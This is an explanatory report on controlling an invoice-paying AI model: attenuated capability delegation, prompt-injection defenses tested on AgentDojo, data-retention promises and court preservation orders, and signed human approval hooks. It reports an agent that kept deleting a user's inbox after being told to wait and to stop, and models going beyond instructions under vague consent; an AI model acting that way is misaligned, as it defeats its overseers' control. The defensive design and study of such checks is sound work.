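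If the invoice contains small print with instructions for the subagent to pay someone else, the gateway will reject the payment. The most the subagent can do with the payment system is pay Northgate $430, which is what the firm wanted, assuming the invoice is genuine.

The alternative is for an employee to paste their own access token into an agent's instructions, which Zagidulin and Caballero say is increasingly common. The firm then can't tell the agent from the employee, just as it can't tell apart agents that share an API key.

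In general, let *A*₀ be the set of requests that the original token permits, and *A*ᵢ the set permitted after the *i*th delegation. Then

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ …

This property, called attenuation, holds however many subagents create subagents of their own.

A macaroon's hashes don't show who added which caveat. Certificate capabilities solve this by having each delegating party digitally sign a statement of what it is granting and to which key. The verifier checks that each signer is the party named in the previous step and that each grant is no broader than the last. Because signatures don't require a shared secret, other organizations can also check the chain.

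Zagidulin and Caballero report that capability designers widely regard it as a mistake for a firm to forbid its assistant from delegating its access at all. An agent that can't delegate openly can still forward another agent's requests as its own or share its key, and the firm would then know less about who was using the access.

### The DIF evaluation

Zagidulin and Caballero's survey compares the main ways to delegate access to agents. The foundation's working group agreed on the text on November 17, 2026, and its steering committee had yet to approve it. The systems fall into three families, according to where the authority is:

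- In a signed token that the agent presents. zCaps and UCANs are two formats for certificate capabilities. KYA-OS builds on zCaps and adds information about who is responsible for an agent.
- On a server that issues tokens. OAuth is the protocol that lets an application such as Slack read a person's Google calendar. AAuth is a draft protocol for agents by one of OAuth's co-authors.
- In the relying party's own policies. Cedar is a policy language from Amazon, and AuthZEN is a protocol for asking a policy engine for a decision.

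The survey has seven required criteria and an optional one:

| Criterion | OAuth | AAuth | zCaps and UCANs | KYA-OS | Cedar | AuthZEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating only part of one's access | Through the server only | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Telling the agent from the party responsible for it | Yes, but weaker with shared secrets | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial |
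| Resisting confused deputy attacks | Partial | Yes, in three of four modes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expressing policies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes, mostly | Partial |
| Chains of delegation | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Working across organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Revocation by the holder or others in the chain | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes, but not by the holder, so Partial | Partial | Partial (draft) |
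| Proof that the sender has a key (optional) | Optional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No system meets every required criterion. zCaps and UCANs do best, but five of the seven criteria concern the mechanics of delegation, which capability systems like these are designed to handle. AuthZEN does worst, largely because it is designed for a different purpose. The editors still object to relying on AuthZEN alone, because its decisions depend on what the requester may do in general, which is ambient authority.

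Unlike capability systems, AAuth deliberately allows an agent called by another to have access that the caller lacks. A server that represents the user evaluates each step against the overall task. According to AAuth's specification, this is more flexible than requiring every grant to be a subset of the last. But a mistake by the server can expand an agent's access, whereas a faulty delegation in a capability chain can't exceed the original grant.

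The editors recommend combining the systems. An identity system could first establish who is responsible for the agent, and a capability chain could then carry the access. Cedar could express the caveats, because zCaps and UCANs have a place for them in the token but no common vocabulary. Software can prove that one Cedar policy permits nothing that another forbids, so a delegator could check a new grant before issuing it.

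### Taking access back

Capabilities can be revoked, despite their reputation, and Miller and colleagues described a simple way to do it. Instead of giving Bob direct access to a resource, Alice gives him access to a program that forwards his messages to it, and she keeps the ability to turn that program off. Once she does, Bob still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the resource. The firm's gateway can cut off the assistant in the same way, because the assistant never receives the passwords for the mail server and payment system behind it.

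Revocation is harder across organizations. Zagidulin and Caballero found that in every system they examined, whoever enforces the limits has to learn of a revocation from somewhere. None of the systems specifies how revocation should work if the network connection is down.

With OAuth, a service that checks tokens locally may not learn that one has been revoked until it expires. AAuth has a similar gap, and the examples in its draft use a one-hour lifetime. With zCaps, anyone in the delegation chain can send a revocation to the resource, which then rejects that grant and everything delegated from it. UCANs also let parties in the chain revoke a grant, but leave it to each deployment to distribute the revocation. In KYA-OS, the verifier checks a published list for every step in the chain and treats the grant as revoked if a list is unreachable. That is the safe choice, but one party's outage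 could stop an agent's legitimate work.

The invoice example is one of the easier cases, because the payment system has to be online to make a payment and can check the firm's own list of revoked tokens each time. For other systems, short token lifetimes limit the damage from a late revocation. If the subagent's token lasts ten minutes, it will expire well before a revocation that takes an hour to arrive.

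### Tests against malicious instructions

Two systems from 2025 apply similar limits to an agent's individual tool calls. Their developers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, and some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without reading the untrusted text. The other reads that text, for example to find the amount on an invoice, but can't use tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy could let the assistant pay an amount taken from an invoice but stop it from sending a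 contract to an email address taken from one.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Even with these guarantees, misleading text can cause the second model to extract the wrong amount, which CaMeL can then pay if the policy allows it.

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), does not change the agent's design but checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A rule might allow transfers only to certain recipients, for example. These checks reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%. As with CaMeL, the protection depends on rules that fit the task, and a firm's work may be less predictable than a benchmark's.

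Checking capability tokens need not slow an agent down much. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) cites a newer token system for agents that verifies a token in less than a millisecond.

### Why the vendor matters less

The gateway's limits hold no matter whose model the assistant uses, even if the model has a backdoor or an attacker has taken full control of the assistant. For this requirement, the firm can therefore admit a vendor it knows nothing about. Unlike a hash or an audit, the limits also don't depend on the program's version, so the firm needs no new evidence after an update.

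This works only if the agent has no other route to the resource. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference design from Cloudflare, puts checks both in the software that handles the agent's tool calls and in the network. Limiting an agent's tools achieves little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. The design does not count instructions in the prompt as enforcement, because an agent can be persuaded to ignore them.

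The checks must also be in systems that the firm controls, or the firm would need evidence about the vendor's software after all.

Finally, the gateway must carry out exactly the action it checked. As with Web Bot Auth, the signature that accompanies some tokens doesn't cover the request's contents, so someone could change the payee without invalidating the signature. Silverlock's solution is to finalize the complete request, including the recipient, before checking it, and then execute exactly that request.

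### Harm within the limits

An agent can do damage without exceeding its limits. If a criminal breaks into a listed supplier's email and sends a false invoice for $450, the assistant may pay it. If the criminal also gets the supplier's bank details changed on the firm's list, the money will go to the criminal.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish evidence that an agent holds delegated authority from evidence that a specific request satisfies the policy in the current circumstances. They propose attaching a cryptographic proof of policy compliance to each request, and have built a partial prototype. But a false invoice for $450 would pass this test too if the policy mentioned only payees and amounts.

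The limits may also be too wide, often because nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* gives the example of an agent that books a rental car to match a flight. If the flight becomes unavailable, the agent has to cancel the car. Nobody could have given it permission to cancel that booking beforehand, because the booking didn't exist, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. Deville proposes that the rental company issue a capability along with the booking that lets only that agent cancel only that booking.

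Silverlock notes that administrators may also grant too much access to avoid support requests. The proposed remedy is to compare the permissions granted for each type of task with those agents used. If a permission goes unused in many successful runs, the system suggests removing it, but an administrator decides, because the permission may be for a rare emergency. Repeated refusals are weak evidence that an agent needs more access, since an attacker could keep trying a forbidden action until it looks routine. Any change applies only to future tasks.

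When something goes wrong, the firm needs to know who is responsible, but a capability can be valid without identifying anyone. KYA-OS names a responsible party at the start of each chain. The firm could instead trace the chain back one step at a time, with each party answering for the one it delegated to. The agent IDs discussed earlier could serve the same purpose.

### Data that leaves by a permitted route

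Limits on individual resources can miss what an agent does with several of them together. Deville reports that Zagidulin calls this the "patchwork problem". An agent may get permission to read from one source and write to another, then combine the two in a way that neither permission was meant to allow. The invoice assistant has to read invoices and make payments, so it could copy one supplier's confidential prices into the reference line of a payment to another supplier.

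Silverlock's design addresses this by reducing an agent's permissions as it works. Suppose a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with the company's ledgers, and posts a summary to an internal channel. It needs to contact the processor at first, but not after it has read the ledgers. When it asks for the ledgers, the system does the following:

1. It holds back the ledger data.
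2. It removes the agent's permission to contact the processor and other outside parties.
3. It waits until every component that enforces permissions has confirmed the change.
4. It releases the data to the agent.

If any component fails to confirm, the agent doesn't get the data. The agent can't regain the removed permissions during the task. If it needs them, it has to start a new task, which inherits the restrictions if any of the protected data is carried into it.

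The agent can still post its summary, and Silverlock acknowledges that the design doesn't prove that every permitted output is safe. A summary could include ledger figures that the channel's readers shouldn't see.

This method also assumes that the agent runs where the firm can control its connections. If the invoice assistant runs on its vendor's server, every invoice it reads has already left the firm. The firm can limit which invoices the vendor receives, perhaps to one folder or one message at a time, but not how long the vendor keeps them.

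## Showing that data is not kept

A retention limit is hard to verify once an invoice has left the firm, because an assistant that secretly keeps a copy behaves exactly like one that deletes it.

The limit also covers every place a copy could be. The vendor complies only if no copy of an invoice remains anywhere more than 24 hours after the vendor receives it. One forgotten backup would violate the limit. No number of clean searches can prove compliance, because there may be a place that nobody thought to search.

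### Where the copies are

Suppose an invoice from Northgate Paper reaches the assistant at 9 a.m. on Monday. The vendor rents its model from an AI laboratory and its servers from a cloud provider. By Tuesday morning, there could be copies in eight places:

| Place | What it holds | Why the copy may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | The invoice text and the model's answer | Later requests can refer back to them |
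| Cache | Values the model computed from the text | Reusing them saves computation |
| Error logs | A message that quotes the invoice | Engineers use old logs to diagnose faults |
| Agent memory | Northgate's bank details | The assistant will need them next month |
| Abuse monitoring | The prompt and the answer | The laboratory looks for misuse over several weeks |
| Backups | Monday night's copy of the vendor's database | Backups are meant to survive deletion |
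| Subcontractors | The scanned image, sent out for text recognition | The subcontractor has its own retention policy |
| Training sets | The invoice and an employee's correction | The vendor wants to improve its product |

Deleting the original file removes none of these. Agent memory is an awkward case because the firm benefits from that copy.

### What "zero data retention" covers

A company's promise is the weakest evidence that it doesn't keep data. Under what the industry calls zero data retention (ZDR), an AI company agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after responding. The customer can sue if the company breaks this promise but usually has no way to notice, so retention under ZDR is a declared property.

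OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *API and data retention* set out the terms for companies that build on their models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | Abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Getting ZDR | OpenAI must approve the customer | On request, separately for each organization |
| Models | OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a model for particular customers, with written notice | Not the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on, except by special arrangement |
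| Features not covered | Stored files, batch jobs, hosted agents | Stored files, batch jobs, hosted agents, code execution |
| Temporary data | Encrypted cache on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours | Cache in memory until it expires |
| Content kept anyway | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Flagged content for up to two years, and whatever the law requires |

Google and Microsoft also offer some form of ZDR, according to *Zero Data Retention in AI*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock gets Amazon's terms instead of Anthropic's.

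These terms depend on the model and the feature as much as on the company, so approving Anthropic as a vendor wouldn't settle whether anyone keeps the invoices. If the assistant's vendor switched to batch processing to save money, Anthropic would store each batch for 29 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block features that ZDR doesn't cover. For customers that handle patient records under the US health privacy law HIPAA, it does block most features outside its HIPAA arrangement, so a similar safeguard for ZDR seems feasible.

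The firm is also not a party to the agreement, which is between the laboratory and the vendor. It should ask the vendor which models and features the assistant uses and whether ZDR applies to them. Even with ZDR, OpenAI's cache could keep data past the firm's deadline. If the assistant sends Monday's invoice to the model that afternoon, the cached values could remain until Tuesday afternoon.

### Keeping data to detect misuse

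AI companies have a safety reason for keeping prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Software that examines each request separately and then discards it could miss the pattern. Anthropic has therefore required 30-day retention for its most capable models since June 9, 2026, even for business customers that previously had zero data retention (ZDR).

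Many of those customers objected. In August, OpenAI announced a system that looks for patterns across requests without giving its staff access to the requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this system with Anthropic's policy. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems examine it and send OpenAI only the category and severity of any problem. The following month, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and warnings go directly to the customer.

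Both designs suit a bank that uses the model directly. In the invoice example, however, the laboratory's customer is the vendor, so the laboratory could truthfully report zero retention while the vendor's cloud account held weeks of the firm's invoices for safety monitoring.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

A vendor that intends to delete data may be legally barred from doing so. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely. OpenAI objected in June 2025 in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, calling the order "sweeping,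 unprecedented".

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without ZDR. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with ZDR were unaffected because OpenAI hadn't stored their prompts or answers.

The duty ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

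In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld separate orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the privacy safeguards: the use of a sample from the tens of billions of existing logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order on how the parties may use the logs.

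In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content. A vendor can therefore face legal trouble for deleting data as well as for keeping it.

The difference between deletion within 24 hours and no storage at all matters to the firm because a preservation order that reached the vendor on Monday afternoon could cover that day's invoices. The firm can't override a court order by contract, but it can require the vendor to report any order the vendor is allowed to disclose.

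### Auditing deletion

An auditor can check whether a company does what it promised. OpenAI displays badges for SOC 2, a type of report in which an accountant assesses a company's controls, and for several ISO standards on security, privacy and AI management. A badge shows that an audit took place, but the firm would have to read the report to learn whether the auditor tested deletion, and on which systems.

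A useful audit would start with a list of every system that receives invoices, including subcontractors' systems. The auditor could then submit fake invoices that contain unique phrases, wait 24 hours, and search each system for those phrases. They should also restore a backup and search it too. If the vendor's deletion program misses one invoice in a hundred, a test with 100 fake invoices has a 63% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a test with 300 has a 95% chance. These figures apply only to the systems on the list, so both tests would miss a copy that an engineer made on a laptop.

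Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, and the reviewer can't alter the log. An auditor could use the log to check whether staff had read customers' data without good reason, but not to confirm that Anthropic had deleted the data afterward.

### Destroying the key

Encryption can make deletion easier to check. Suppose the vendor encrypts each invoice *M* with its own key *K* and stores only the result:

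*C* = Enc(*K*, *M*)

Backups then contain *C* instead of *M*. After 24 hours, the vendor destroys *K*, and every copy of *C* becomes unreadable at once, including any that the vendor has lost track of. An auditor now has to find every copy of the key rather than every copy of the invoice, which is much easier if the key never leaves a hardware device built to prevent its export.

The vendor needs at least one key per day, or it would lose Tuesday's invoices when it deleted Monday's. The bigger problem is that the vendor has to decrypt an invoice before the model can read it. Any copy of the decrypted text, such as one in an error log, stays readable after the vendor deletes the key.

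A customer can also hold the encryption key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes an option in which a customer creates a key in its own cloud account, and Anthropic uses it to encrypt data such as chats and files. The customer's cloud provider logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. A customer who disables the key can check the logs to confirm that nobody has used it since, but can't see what happened to text that Anthropic decrypted earlier.

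### Private AI clouds

A stronger approach is to run the model on computers that can't keep the data. Apple's 2024 design, *Private Cloud Compute*, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone's own models. Apple's engineers started by observing that outsiders generally can't verify a cloud company's promise not to log something. The company may also be unable to keep that promise. A software update could add logging that accidentally captures personal data, or an administrator could copy user data while trying to fix a failing server.

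Apple's system works as follows:

1. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit.
2. The user's device checks a server's attestation and proceeds only if the measurements are in the log.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The equipment that routes the request doesn't have the key.
4. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.
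5. Whenever the server restarts, its security chip creates new random keys for the data storage and doesn't save the old ones, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. They can send out only the kinds of log entries and statistics that Apple has defined in advance. Key destruction happens only at a restart, so between restarts users depend on the software to delete each request correctly.

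Outside researchers can download the published software, compare it with the log and look for ways that data could escape, but they get the source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Apple can also take up to 90 days to publish software after it enters the log, so a phone may accept a version that no outsider has examined. The hardware requires more trust because users can't repeat the checks on it. Apple photographs the components at high resolution and seals each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data center.

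Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs its Gemini models on its own chips with similar protections. For the first version, outsiders mostly have to rely on an auditor. Google called the audit a "foundational step" and promised more independent verification later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), considered its overall coverage reasonable but reported limits for a few components, in areas including outgoing data and crash dumps (copies of a program's memory made when it fails). The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC found three problems in the attestation mechanism and a timing flaw that could, in some conditions, reveal who sent a request. Google considered the timing flaw low-risk because so many people use the system at once.

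In June 2026 Apple extended its own system to Google's data centers, where it uses Nvidia GPUs and Intel's TDX. Attackers with physical access have broken TDX, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions that would make such an attack harder. Apple records all the Google hardware in the system in an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger, so a key stolen from a server not in the ledger shouldn't be enough to join. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to publish all the software, as before, and to phase in the full protections over the summer.

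A small vendor that couldn't build its own chips could adopt OpenPCC, an open standard for AI services that store no prompts or answers. Its developers, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, also released open-source code that implements it. The invoice vendor could run the model under OpenPCC and let the firm's software check the attestation before sending anything. Its assistant would still need to store its list of pending invoices, and that storage would need separate evidence.

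### Sending less

The firm needs none of this evidence for data it never sends. If *M* is the full invoice and the firm sends only an extract *f*(*M*), the vendor can't retain more than *f*(*M*), whatever its software does. This is called data minimization, and it is the only part of the retention requirement that the firm can enforce itself while the assistant runs on the vendor's machines.

The assistant may need only the order number, the amount and the due date to decide whether to pay Northgate. The firm's gateway could extract these and replace Northgate's name with a random code, such as "supplier 7Q4". When the assistant requests a payment to that supplier, the payment system uses the code to look up the bank details. The vendor never receives the name or the account number.

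The firm can also store the assistant's memory on its own systems. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, stores an agent's notes on the customer's side, although any note the model reads still goes to Anthropic in a prompt.

Sending less data makes the assistant less useful in some ways. It couldn't notice that the account number on an invoice differs from last month's, which is a common sign of fraud, so the firm's own software would have to check. The gateway may also miss details it should remove, such as a phone number in an unusual place. And the firm has to know in advance which details matter, which is easier for an assistant that handles invoices than for one that answers general email.

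### Records that someone has to keep

Deletion can also conflict with a duty to keep records. The EU AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. An invoice assistant probably isn't high-risk, but a firm would still want a record of what the assistant did. A requirement that the vendor "keeps nothing" would rule that out.

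The conflict is smaller if the requirement separates the invoice's contents from the record of what happened. For most systems, the Act doesn't require logs to contain the full text of every input. The firm could write:

- The vendor and its subcontractors delete each invoice, and anything from which its contents could be recovered, within 24 hours, including from backups.
- For six months, the vendor keeps the time of each action, the type of action, its outcome, the versions of the program and model, and a tag that identifies the invoice.
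- The firm keeps the invoices and the details of each payment in its own records.

If the tag were a plain hash of the invoice, someone could use it to test guesses about the invoice's contents. An attacker who knew everything on Northgate's invoice except an amount of up to $5,000 would have only 500,000 possibilities to try, which a computer could do almost instantly. The firm should instead compute the tag with a secret key, as HMAC(*K*, *M*), and keep *K* to itself. In a dispute, it can produce the invoice and show that the tag matches the vendor's record.

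Existing products only partly separate contents from records. Anthropic keeps a feed of customers' activity for six years, while it keeps chats and files in its web application for a period that the customer sets. But it keeps session transcripts from some of its desktop tools for six years by default, so a firm has to check what a "record" contains before agreeing to let a vendor keep it.

A record without contents is less useful when something goes wrong. If the assistant reads $430 on an invoice as $4,300, the vendor's record will show when this happened and which model was running, but not the input or the output. The firm could run the invoice through the assistant again, but the model might read it correctly this time.

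## Requiring human approval before an action

If the assistant misreads $430 as $4,300, a log helps the firm only after the money has gone. An employee who sees the payment before it goes out can stop it, so the firm's third requirement is that a person approve any payment above $500.

### One payment through a confirmation hook

Suppose Northgate Paper sends an invoice for $1,200, and the firm has put the confirmation hook in its payment gateway. The payment could go like this:

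1. The assistant sends the gateway a complete request, *r*: $1,200 from the firm's main account to Northgate's account, for invoice 2207.
2. The gateway stores *r* under a unique number, *u*, and holds it. The assistant has no other route to the bank.
3. The gateway shows an employee the payee, the account number and the amount. It takes these from *r*, not from the assistant's description of the payment.
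4. The employee approves on a phone, which signs the approval with a private key, *s*. Here H is a hash function and *t* is the time when the approval expires:

   *a* = Sign(*s*; H(*r*), *u*, *t*)

5. The bank interface, the program that sends payments to the bank, receives a payment *r*′ along with the approval. It checks the signature and the time, checks that H(*r*′) = H(*r*), and checks that nobody has used *u* before. It then marks *u* as used and sends the payment.

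If the assistant raises the amount to $1,250 after the employee approves, the hashes no longer match and the bank interface rejects the payment. The employee would have to approve the new amount.

The assistant must not be able to use the key. If the assistant runs on the employee's computer under the employee's account, and the employee approves actions by clicking a button in a browser there, the assistant may be able to click the button itself.

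### How an approval can go wrong

The hash prevents an approval from being used for a changed request, and the unique number *u* prevents it from being used twice. The bank interface has to check *u* and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the payment that arrive together could both pass the check, and Northgate would get $2,400.

A misleading summary is harder to prevent, because the signature proves what the employee approved but not what they understood. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 of those 105, the prompt was uninformative. Such prompts typically show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

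Payments are easier to describe, since the payee and the amount cover most of what matters. But the approval screen could show the name "Northgate Paper" with a criminal's account number, so the gateway should compare the number with the firm's records and warn the employee if it has changed. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, also lets an agent attach a reference to the user's original instruction, which the approval screen can display.

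An agent can also split a large payment into several below $500, so the firm might need a cumulative limit. The gateway could apply the $500 threshold to each payee's weekly total. But a supplier that legitimately sends two $430 invoices a week would then trigger a prompt every week, and people read prompts less carefully when they get many of them.

### Where to put the hook

| Location | What holds the action | What the firm can verify |
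|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The model obeys a sentence such as "ask before you pay" | Only that the model asked in the cases the firm tried |
| The agent software | The vendor's program stops the tool call | Which version is running, if the vendor offers attestation, and how that version behaves, by test or audit |
| The resource | The firm's payment system holds the payment | That unapproved payments fail, by attempting some |

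Telling the agent to wait for approval is the weakest kind of hook. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her go-ahead. It began deleting them anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". In a post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Yue explains that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction. She told it three times in three minutes to stop, but it kept running commands. A firm that had tested this hook only on the small inbox would have missed the failure.

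A hook in the agent software doesn't depend on the model's memory, but someone can switch it off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The firm therefore needs evidence about a product's settings as well as its version.

The firm can test the hook at the resource without the vendor's help. It can use the assistant's credentials to attempt a $501 payment with no approval, then with an expired approval, one that has already been used, and one for a different payee. All four attempts should fail.

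The IETF draft has an authorization server enforce approval by issuing an access token only after the user confirms the agent's proposal. The vendor can't skip this step if the payment system accepts only these tokens. The payment system still has to check that each payment matches what the user confirmed.

### Attesting the facts behind an action

An employee asked to approve a payment for paper can't tell from the payment screen whether the paper arrived. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that independent sources confirm such facts before an agent can act. The proposal is modeled on how institutions treat physicians, who may reason as they like but can't prescribe a controlled drug without a valid registration and other evidence.

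The agent has no authority to carry out the designated actions itself. It submits each proposed action to a central program, the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of required attestations. The agent collects these attestations from the responsible systems. Each system checks one fact and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed policy, which refuses by default. If the policy permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrowly scoped token for it.

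For an invoice, the purchasing system could attest that the firm ordered the paper, and the warehouse could attest that it arrived. Requiring both would stop the false $450 invoice from a hacked supplier, which the payment limits let through. Because the identifier is random and not a hash of the request, the hub would also have to record the exact payee and amount with it.

Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept and worked through two examples. In one, an agent may release software only if the tests pass, two reviewers have approved the code, and a scan finds no serious vulnerabilities. The other concerns prescribing. The paper reports no measurements, so it's unclear how long the attestations take to collect or how often they would block legitimate work. The hub also can't verify that a signed statement is true, and an agent could still pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that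 each meet the requirements.

### Defining an execution grant

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the steps between a decision and its execution. It specifies what a system must do before anyone can claim that it released authority for one exact action and nothing else.

In the worked example, a treasury department asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. The agent has to turn this into a proposal that specifies every detail, in this case 7,500 USDC to Alice with a maximum fee. A program checks the proposal against the original request and two policies. It also requires current evidence that Alice is an approved recipient, that the balance is sufficient, and that enough people have approved the transfer. If any of this evidence is missing, expired or conflicting, the program rejects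 the proposal.

If all the conditions are met, the system records the decision and issues a single-use grant. It checks the conditions again before the money is transferred. The grant becomes invalid if the recipient changes or the approval expires.

Wu and colleagues tested a small reference program on this kind of transfer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 34 proposals, some valid and some faulty | The expected decision and reason every time |
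| 15 checks on altered, expired, revoked or used authority | The expected outcome every time |
| 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant | Exactly one transfer in each trial |
| 100 races between using a grant and revoking it | No transfer after a revocation |

These results show that the rules are precise enough to program. The transfers were simulated, the grants were in one computer's memory, and the same team wrote the program and the tests.

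The specification has four levels of conformance. At Level 0, a system gives a yes-or-no decision with a consistent reason. At Level 1, the decision covers one exact action. Level 2 adds the single-use grant and is the minimum for claiming full conformance. Level 3 requires a separately specified verifier, published tests, and comparisons between implementations. A firm could ask a vendor for Level 2 conformance, which is a far more specific requirement than "human in the loop". But the claim covers only the interface the vendor names, and a grant gives no protection if the assistant can reach the bank some other way.

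The strict version could also be awkward because a grant becomes invalid if the recorded state of the account changes, and in the example that state includes the balance. If an employee takes an hour to approve one payment and another payment leaves the account in the meantime, the first needs a new decision.

### How often people say yes

Both proposals can prove that someone approved a payment, but not that the person looked at it. People tend to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

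Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic reported 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

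To measure how carefully people review requests, an experimenter has to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of those testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

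The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so a bookkeeper who handles the firm's money may do better. Anthropic also used the study to promote an alternative, auto mode, in which a model reviews each action. That model blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116, of which the testers caught 6. Adding the testers' review would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

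In an earlier test, the model let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that in the cases it missed, the model usually recognized the danger but treated an earlier, vaguer consent as covering the new action. A hook that accepts only a signature on the exact request can't apply earlier consent to a new action.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny each action, and allowed these seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly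 everyone did. Excluding that action, the rate is 32%.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because these people saw only the actions their own rules referred to them, and some joined after random assignment had ended. Still, writing the rules didn't make people stricter. All groups reported a high sense of control, so a firm can't rely on its employees' impression that they are in charge.

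### How habits change with experience

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Deadlines also make developers less careful.

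People say they check requests more closely when the stakes are higher. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of participants reported doing so for requests that involve writing, deleting or extra privileges.

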